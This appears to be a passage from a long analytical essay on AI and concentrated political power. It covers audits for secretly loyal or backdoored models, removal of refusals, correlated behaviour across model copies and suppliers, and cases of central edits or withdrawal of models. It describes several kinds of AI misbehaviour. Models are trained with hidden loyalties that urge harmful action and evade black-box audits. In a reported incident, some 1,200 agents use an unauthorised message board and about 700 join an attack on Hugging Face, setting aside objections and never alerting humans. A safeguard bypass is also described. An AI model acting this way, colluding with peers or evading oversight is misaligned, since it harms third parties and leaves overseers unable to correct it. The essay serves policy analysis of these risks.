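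Games with human teams are slow, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an AI agent investigate them repeatedly. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation and 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the model, averaging across all the tools 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

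An auditor can try more than once, and if each audit had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success, five audits would find the behavior about 89 per cent of the time. But 35.5 per cent is an average, and success rates varied widely with the behavior and the tools. Using conversation alone, the investigator recognised an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but a bias against regulating AI in only 1 of 16 attempts on one kind of target. At that rate, five audits would find the bias 28 per cent of the time. With certain extra tools, the investigator found the same bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, so the choice of tool can matter far more than repetition. Outside a game, an auditor with ten guesses would also have to work out which, if any, was correct.

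Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, came closer to the political case by training small open-weight models to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged harmful action. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. In tests, the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time where the user held such views, at most 2.5 per cent of the time where the user didn't, and at most 1 per cent of the time for a different politician.

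They then audited the models by questioning them in five ways, with auditors given varying amounts of prior knowledge. Auditors who didn't know the politician's identity found nothing in more than 3,000 attempts, even when they knew what kind of situation triggered the loyalty. When they knew the politician, they succeeded in zero to 17 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the way of questioning. An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better without the politician's name.

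This looks bad for institutions that would rely on such audits, but the auditors had neither access to the model's internals nor the training data, both important resources. Lamerton and Roger didn't test audits with access to the internals. They did have another model rate samples of the training data for suspicious content, and five of the seven samples with the highest rating came from the planted material. Even in the most diluted data, one of the three top-rated samples did. These numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers might evade this kind of monitoring. A ministry that buys a finished model also wouldn't normally see the training data.

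Auditors could also begin with a list of possible beneficiaries. Checking 100 of them in 50 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Checking only five, such as the developer's chief executive, the head of government and a few foreign states, would take 5,000. The auditors would also need to run the same checks on an ordinary model, because Lamerton and Roger found that models not trained to be loyal sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

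Reading a model's internal activity may help, but results so far are mixed. The investigator in *AuditBench* did best with tools that generated many varied prompts, and less well with tools that read the model's internal activity. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), two methods that read models' internal activity caught about 40 per cent of the lies the models told about their hidden goals, while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of honest answers. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully worked about as well.

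A method with those rates could be quite good for auditing a model before anyone uses it, though it would be useless for checking every sentence that a ministry's copies produce. If an auditor asked 50 questions that the model would lie about, the method would flag about 20 answers, compared with one for an honest model. The auditor would still have to ask about a subject on which the model lies.

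Detection also doesn't have to be certain to discourage a plotter. If an executive's secretly loyal models had to pass four independent audits, each with a 35.5 per cent chance of exposing them, they would have only a 17 per cent chance of passing all four. His real odds would be better, since a loyalty that escapes one audit will often escape the next for the same reason. But he would also have to consider that he would lose his job, and possibly his freedom, if he were caught.

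### A fixed trigger and a flexible loyalty

The models in *Sleeper Agents* and the politician experiment fall well short of one that could help someone take over a state. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that in an ordinary backdoor, the attacker decides during training both the behavior and what triggers it. For example, a model might insert a flaw into code whenever a prompt mentions a certain year. This could do great damage, but the attacker has to foresee the situation in which the behavior will be needed.

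A flexible loyalty would work even in tasks that nobody foresaw. Suppose the copies of a model used by a ministry, the police and the tax office all secretly served the same executive. One might draft a contract to favour his company, another might neglect a complaint against him, and a third might select his rivals for audit. Each copy would have to recognise his interests, judge when it could act undetected, and choose an action that fitted its job. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers a loyalty of this kind, which a model would pursue all the time, with no password needed to trigger it.

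*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* measures loyalties by how wide a range of situations triggers them and how freely the model chooses what to do. Lamerton and Roger's models are narrow on both measures, though less so than a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase. The models had to recognise a kind of user and respond in conversation, but they always did the same sort of thing for the same person. The agenda treats narrow loyalties as feasible and leaves open whether current methods could produce broad ones. *AI Integrity* (2026) similarly concludes that basic backdoors are already possible but that current models lack the abilities a sophisticated secret loyalty would require.

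Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty they instilled in models took far more training than a simple trigger with a fixed reply, which suggests that more flexible behavior is harder to install. A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* expects the opposite. The commenter argues that models have learned from human writing how people with hidden agendas behave, so a fairly small amount of training might bring out the whole pattern. The politician experiment doesn't settle this, because its models were small and might fail at a deception that a much larger model could manage.

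The agenda's closest example from a deployed product is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, people discovered that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, nobody deliberately built in this behavior, and its discovery shows only that people can detect a crude preference.

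Some defences would fail against an insider, because someone who can change a model's training might also change the model that monitors it. The agenda therefore recommends that governments get their auditing tools from someone other than the supplier they are auditing. It also advises developers to restrict access to the training process, including for executives.

### Who can remove the refusals

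Even if audits caught every secret loyalty, whoever trains a model to refuse could also train it not to. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, created examples of bad behavior for *AuditBench* using a "Helpful-Only" version of Claude Sonnet, meaning one trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Such versions are useful in safety research, but a ministry running one would probably get much less resistance from it than from the Claude that Anthropic sells.

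Anthropic can also change its written rules. Lawfare objects to the name "constitution" because a real one protects people by limiting their ruler's power, and Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do that. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the American constitution gets part of its strength from being hard to amend. But he thinks it is far too early to make Anthropic's equally hard to change, because it is a second draft at best and the company will need to correct it as it learns more. He is probably right, but a future chief executive would have the same freedom to delete the passage about illegitimate power.

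That passage could still hinder a plot inside the company. If every copy of Claude refused to help with a power grab, an executive who wanted a more obedient successor would need human engineers to train it, and they might refuse or reveal the plan. This protection would weaken if the executive could use a compliant model instead, and a helpful-only version might be good enough.

A government that holds the weights of its own copies can also remove the refusals, and it can do so openly. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says that protecting a model's integrity aims to prevent unauthorised or secret edits to its weights, training data and training infrastructure. If a president announces the change and a compliant legislature approves it, the edit is neither unauthorised nor secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance,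 market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties of this kind. All three depend on people outside the model who are still able to object.

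## Experiments on how alike copies and rival models behave

The earlier calculations assumed that 100 copies of one model would all give the same answer to an order, while models from three suppliers would usually answer independently. These assumptions make a shared model look dangerous and several suppliers look safe. Researchers have measured how accurate each assumption is, though mostly with exam questions, slogans and job applications rather than orders from a minister.

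### Why copies of one model give different answers

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token *i* a score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *T* is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set. The lower it is, the more often the software picks the most likely token.

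Suppose a copy's reply to an order begins with either "approved" or "refused", and the rest of the reply follows from that word. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "approved" is 0.7 and that of "refused" is 0.3. At 0.5 they become 0.84 and 0.16, and near zero every copy that receives the same text approves. A deployer can therefore make copies act more alike just by lowering the temperature. In the newspaper example, lowering it to near zero would raise the chance of success from 34 per cent to almost 100.

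Because a model's answers are sampled, a plotter with a private copy may also be able to get compliance by repeating a request without rewording it. If the model complies only 5 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one compliant answer in 100 attempts is 99.4 per cent.

Copies also vary because the scores depend on all the text each copy has received, so two copies with different files or instructions can disagree even at a temperature of zero. But copies that load the same instructions shift in the same direction, so this variation doesn't make them as independent as 100 officials.

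Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much sampling alone makes answers vary. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and had each model answer each request 50 times. They compared the answers using software that converts a text's meaning into a list of numbers. Identical answers score 1, and randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Even at a temperature of 2, with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8.

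The random pairs are mostly answers to different prompts, so any two sensible answers to the same prompt look very similar by comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticise this comparison. They attribute much of the reported similarity to the models answering the same prompt, though some remains unexplained. They also found that different prompts reliably produced more varied answers, and they leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

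None of these similarity scores measured decisions. Two memos about a newspaper's tax returns could discuss the same facts in the same words, reach opposite conclusions, and still score as highly similar. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80 of 100 copies would carry out an order.

### An unplanned test with 1,200 agents

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence about how AI agents make decisions. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone, and some had impossible tasks. Agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

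The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

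The 1,200 include agents that were not on the board at the time of the attack, so the gap between the two totals does not mean that some 500 agents refused. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. METR describes one agent that decided not to take part at all because it judged the activity malicious.

No central order caused this. The agents' tasks didn't tell them to cooperate, though an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents became coordinators. The most active early coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was running, but it didn't lead the attack. METR used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 wanted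 information about how the test would score them. Most faced the same kind of problem, so they had the same reason to join.

Participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that an early step worked. Another agent noted that the attack was outside its task's intended scope, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Ghanaian officers Singh studied reasoned similarly about joining coups. The incident suggests that copies can set aside an objection when other copies appear to have agreed, though METR couldn't test what each agent would have done alone.

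A common origin may also have made it easier for the agents to work together. They often seemed to understand messages with very little context, which METR suggests may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Human plotters have to explain their plans to each other, which takes time and gives others something to report.

The copies did behave differently in other respects. One agent limited what it did inside Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risks, but carried on with the attack. Another vetoed a proposal to email an outside researcher because it considered this manipulative, though METR thinks it probably took part in the attack too. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, while one promised to do so and then tried to delay. They had different reasons to act because they had different budgets left and had read different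 messages. The copies varied a good deal in their roles and the limits they set, but much less in whether they joined, so this kind of variation won't stop an order that needs 60 of 100 agents to carry it out.

The agents also behaved alike in not alerting humans. METR's search found between three and six that considered it, but none that did it. If 1,200 people had decided independently, each with even a one per cent chance of talking, at least one would almost certainly have talked. Some of the agents saw no way to reach a human, and one reasoned that reporting was not its task. A ministry could give its copies a reporting channel, but adding more copies would not make a report more likely if none of them is disposed to use it.

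The figures may not apply to a typical AI workforce. The agents that found the board had usually been given impossible tasks and had started looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI calls the main model "highly persistent". METR had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts and warns that this AI made mistakes. The agents were also disregarding OpenAI's rules, so the incident is better evidence that copies can act together without anyone in charge than that one person could direct them. But for most of the period any agent could post under any name, so a person with access to the board might have been able to pose as a coordinator.

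### Mistakes that rival models share

Nearly all the agents in that incident were copies of one model. A government that buys models from several companies hopes they will behave more independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make independent mistakes by looking at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, a pair gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

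Models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often, and so did accurate models, even if they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A government that bought both models might be little more independent than if it had bought only one.

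These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models give the same wrong answer across all questions. If two models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions, independently, both are wrong on 4 per cent. If they agree on 60 per cent of those, they share a wrong answer on only 2.4 per cent of all questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to measuring how often models fail together. They build on an older measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, with how often this would happen if they were independent, *c*<sub>exp</sub>:

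$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both be wrong on 1 per cent, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.82. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, *k* is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

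Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. Wrong answers in the tests' answer keys might explain some of it, because good models will all be marked wrong on those questions, which will make up a larger share of the best models' errors.

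Kim and colleagues' results have the same weakness, as does an older finding in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) that 37 models all failed the same 160 exam questions, sometimes with the same wrong answer. Models' errors are also correlated outside exams, but these correlations are hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Part of this correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

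In Jiang and colleagues' study, different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from copies of one model were somewhat more alike. Both comparisons use answers to the same requests, so the objection about random pairs affects this difference less. Two models from the same Chinese company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

Rival models differ much more in what they refuse, as the wide range of refusal rates in Martorell and colleagues' test shows. Training on much of the same public text may give models similar beliefs, while each developer decides separately how cautious to make them. This is a problem for a state that relies on competition, because differences in caution help a usurper find one willing supplier, and similar beliefs would make it easier to mislead all the models.

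### The cost of monoculture

Computer scientists use the word monoculture for the reliance of many institutions on the same model or on models that behave alike. The term comes from farming, where farmers who all plant the same variety of crop can lose everything to one disease. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in a 2021 model of hiring that each firm may have good reason to adopt a shared algorithm even though the firms would do better overall without it.

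In a small example of the same kind, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm. Chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm has a recruiter who ranks the candidates correctly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise puts the best one last and the middle one first. The two recruiters err independently. An algorithm available to both firms makes the same mistake 10 per cent of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

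| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.85 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each averages 5.00, compared with 5.30 if both keep their recruiters. When both use the algorithm, the best candidate goes unhired whenever it errs, which is 10 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for two recruiters, who must both err for that to happen.

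The same could happen to a police force and a court that both check warrants. If police lawyers and judges each independently miss 20 per cent of unlawful warrants, 4 per cent get past both. If both institutions switch to the same model, which misses 10 per cent, each becomes more accurate, but 10 per cent now get past both because they miss the same warrants. Neither institution has a reason to notice, because its own record has improved.

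Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate how rival models would affect hiring. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms had used one model with identical rankings, 75 per cent would have got none. Rival models therefore left far fewer applicants without interviews than a single model would have, but their rankings were far from independent. Some agreement is desirable because some applicants are unsuitable, and human recruiters would also agree about many of them.

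Similarly, every office's model might misread the same fact about a citizen, who then couldn't get a permit, a loan or a public job anywhere. The refusals would look like a blacklist to that citizen, even though nobody had made one.

### Similar models with different owners

A shared mistake gives nobody power by itself. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they distinguish whoever sets the goals from the system they use. If two suppliers' models both misread an emergency law, neither supplier controls the error in this sense, because neither set it as a goal and neither can make the other's model misread the next law.

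Two models can make the same mistake without one party controlling both. Suppose the police and the tax office use models from different companies, and both models wrongly conclude that the emergency law allows searches without a warrant. If the company that supplies the police corrects its model, the tax office's model will still make the mistake. A party that controlled both models could correct both, or correct neither because the mistake was useful. Conversely, a president could order two agencies to raid a newspaper even if their models had never made the same mistake in any test.

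Correlated errors are therefore weak evidence that competition between suppliers has failed. Each company can still refuse a rival's request, expose the rival's hidden loyalties or take over its contracts. A state can require by law that rival models answer alike, but then the similarity results from control, and the state holds the power.

### When one argument could persuade every model

Similarity between models matters politically when someone who controls none of them needs all of them to accept the same thing. A plotter might forge a court ruling that parliament has been lawfully dissolved and send it to the army, the police and the broadcasting regulator. If their models have similar weaknesses, a forgery that fools one has a good chance of fooling the rest.

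Suppose each model accepts 10 per cent of forged rulings. A forgery that fools one model then has a 10 per cent chance of fooling a second if the models are independent, but a 55 per cent chance if their errors overlap as in the earlier example, with *k* at 0.5. With that much overlap, a forgery that a plotter had tested successfully on one supplier's model would probably fool a rival's. The 0.5 is only an illustration. None of these studies sent the same forgery or legal pretext to several suppliers' models to see how often all of them accepted it. A government would learn more from that experiment than from another set of exam questions.

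*AI in Government* (prue, 2025), an essay on LessWrong, describes a fictional diplomatic crisis in which several governments' models have similar designs and training data. The models all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war and recommend aggressive countermeasures, and officials take their agreement as confirmation. The essay offers no data for this scenario and calls it somewhat absurd, but officials could easily misread agreement this way. Three similar models that agree provide less evidence than three independent advisers who agree, and a minister who sees only the recommendations can't tell whether they were reached independently.

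A legal loophole could spread in the same way, because models trained on the same court judgments and commentaries may all accept it. But a legal argument is harder to keep secret than a forgery, because offices that rely on it may have to state it. Opponents can then answer it, and a good argument that the order is unlawful might also persuade every model.

Similarity between models also weakens checking. A government might ask one supplier's model to review the work of another supplier's model, but Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after they accounted for accuracy. They tested nine judges on answers from 39 models. One judge marked 71 per cent of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67 per cent of those from a more capable rival, although the small model scored 41 per cent on a multiple-choice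 version of the test and the rival scored 51 per cent. A reviewer will approve bad arguments if it makes the same errors in reasoning as the model it reviews.

Two rival models that read the same forged court ruling may both believe it. Giving each office its own way to check rulings with the court may therefore protect better against this kind of deception than buying a model from another supplier.

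## Cases in which one party changed or withdrew every copy

Someone who can edit the copies' instructions or cut off access to them doesn't need to fool them with a forged court ruling, as a plotter without that control might. Between May 2025 and December 2026, companies and governments edited instructions and cut off access, or threatened to. Most of the copies involved chatted with the public or wrote software, so little depended on them politically. But the cases show how fast a central change spreads, who can order one, and how soon other people notice.

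### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people who mention it on X, the social network that Musk also owns. The copies that do this load a shared set of instructions before they reply. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited those instructions. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when, in an example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics.

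xAI called the edit an unauthorised modification that required a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that somebody had got round the company's review process for such edits, and that xAI reversed the change and promised further checks on its employees. Grok appeared to work normally the next day, but xAI didn't reveal who was responsible, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The company had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. If these explanations are true, staff twice changed Grok's political answers without approval in about three months. The people who might hold central control therefore include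 some who rank well below the chief executive.

xAI made the next change on purpose. Over the weekend of 4 July it added a line to Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. Late on 7 July an update to other code went live, and Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, was that the update had accidentally brought back some old instructions. Sixteen hours passed before the company paused Grok's replies. It then removed the code and published new instructions.

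xAI blamed the accident, but the line it had added deliberately pointed in the same direction, and from outside it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Musk also blamed the model itself. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

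So a person with full control of the instructions may still not get the behavior he wants from every copy. This limit seems to matter more for a model's general outlook than for a specific habit. When Grok 4 turned out to be searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI adjusted the instructions again, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). A usurper who wanted copies to be ruthless but otherwise sensible might be more likely to run into Musk's difficulty than one who wanted them to ignore complaints about one company.

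### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers but kept its other models running.

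According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order was prompted by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the method revealed nothing especially dangerous. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Access returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began (McCann, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026).

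Most of this is Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in making the bypass sound minor. But the speed of the suspension isn't in dispute. Every customer in the world lost access to the model within hours because of one letter, and no court or legislature considered the suspension first. A foreign ministry that had moved its work to Fable 5 that week would have had to find a substitute over the weekend.

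Customers could still turn to Anthropic's older models or to a rival's. This is the best evidence in these cases that competition limits what a withdrawal can achieve. Competition would have mattered less if Fable 5 had been far ahead of every other model, or if the government had sent the same letter to every American developer.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but American customers also lost access and had every reason to complain. A company that could verify its users' identities might have cut off only the people the order covered. A ruler who wanted to weaken an opposition party or a newspaper would find selective cutoffs much more useful, since everyone else could keep working. Identity checks may be a sensible precaution against criminals, but they would also make this kind of targeting possible.

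The suspension gave the government a strong bargaining position. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had changed how it handled every user's requests. The company also promised that designated officials would get expanded early access to future models that matter for national security, and that its staff would help test them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Officials who test models before release may well catch dangers, but they will also be in a good position to ask for other changes.

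### OpenAI's notice to Cursor, and ordinary retirements

Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which by then also owned X and xAI, finished buying the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't provide future ones. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

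The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement, under which Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained its most advanced one, Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power.

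The notice was a threat that led to a contract, and a company might put pressure on a government that relied on it in roughly the same way. But the threat was weak, because Cursor had 76 days to prepare and could already offer its users Grok and other models. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). An institution without these alternatives would have little legal protection. European rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not customers whose provider cuts them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

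Developers withdraw models far more often for commercial reasons. In June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and several related models would stop accepting requests from customers' software on 11 December. Versions that customers have fine-tuned stop on the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A police force that had fine-tuned a rented model on its own case files would lose that version along with the original. Fine-tuning therefore gives an institution little independence if the developer still runs the machines.

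Google's method is less disruptive and harder to notice. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google redirects requests for two of its older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December 2026. A customer's software keeps working, but its answers may change. Google announced the date in advance and its motive was presumably upkeep, but the same mechanism could put a model with different dispositions into thousands of offices without staff seeing anything unusual.

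### Anthropic and the Department of War

In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked the company to drop every restriction on Claude's use, and in January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

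The department held that the armed forces decide which lawful operations to carry out and that a supplier has no say. At the February meeting where Hegseth mentioned his other vendors, he added that they "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3.47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

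*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that the court in California suspended the president's ban and one designation on 26 March. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reports that the judges saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side. They gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the department obtained vital technology during a military conflict.

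The final rulings matched the earlier ones. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and should have given the company a chance to respond first. The judge found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating for a contract immediately after the ban and were still discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model. In September the appeals court upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one.

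Much of the difference comes from the statutes. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case refers to "any person". The Washington majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought that this statute also required bad intent. The majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

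Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had once said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. That fear is reasonable, but a police chief planning an unlawful raid could describe a model's refusal in much the same words. If courts treat a disposition to refuse as a defect, suppliers that want government contracts will have a strong reason to train it out of their models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the ruling could affect other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

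Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but the California court's permanent injunction still blocks the wider ban.

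Some of Anthropic's rivals accepted the clause it had refused. xAI reportedly did so a few days before the president's order, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of it. OpenAI agreed to all lawful uses, but said that its contract and technical safeguards still ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Whether OpenAI gave up limits that Anthropic kept depends on how the contract works in practice, and any limit that rests on existing law could disappear if the law changes.

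The dispute can be read as a private company checking the state. Anthropic refused the government's demands, even under threat, and won in one court. The department also set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic, seven months after the president's order, which suggests that it could not replace Claude quickly.

Competition among suppliers may have limited what Anthropic's refusal achieved. The department needed only one supplier that would accept its terms, and it found at least one within the day. Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The California judge agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. Anthropic won only on how the government may punish a company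 that refuses, and nobody asked either court to rule on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

On balance, the second reading seems closer to the truth. Anthropic got a delay of some months and a great deal of publicity, much like a senior official who resigns in protest. The public can now learn far more about the government's demands from the court record than it would have from a private negotiation. Delay and publicity can matter in an executive takeover, where voters and judges have time to react. In a coup they would probably make no difference, because the supplier couldn't switch off the copies already in use.

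### Many suppliers under one government

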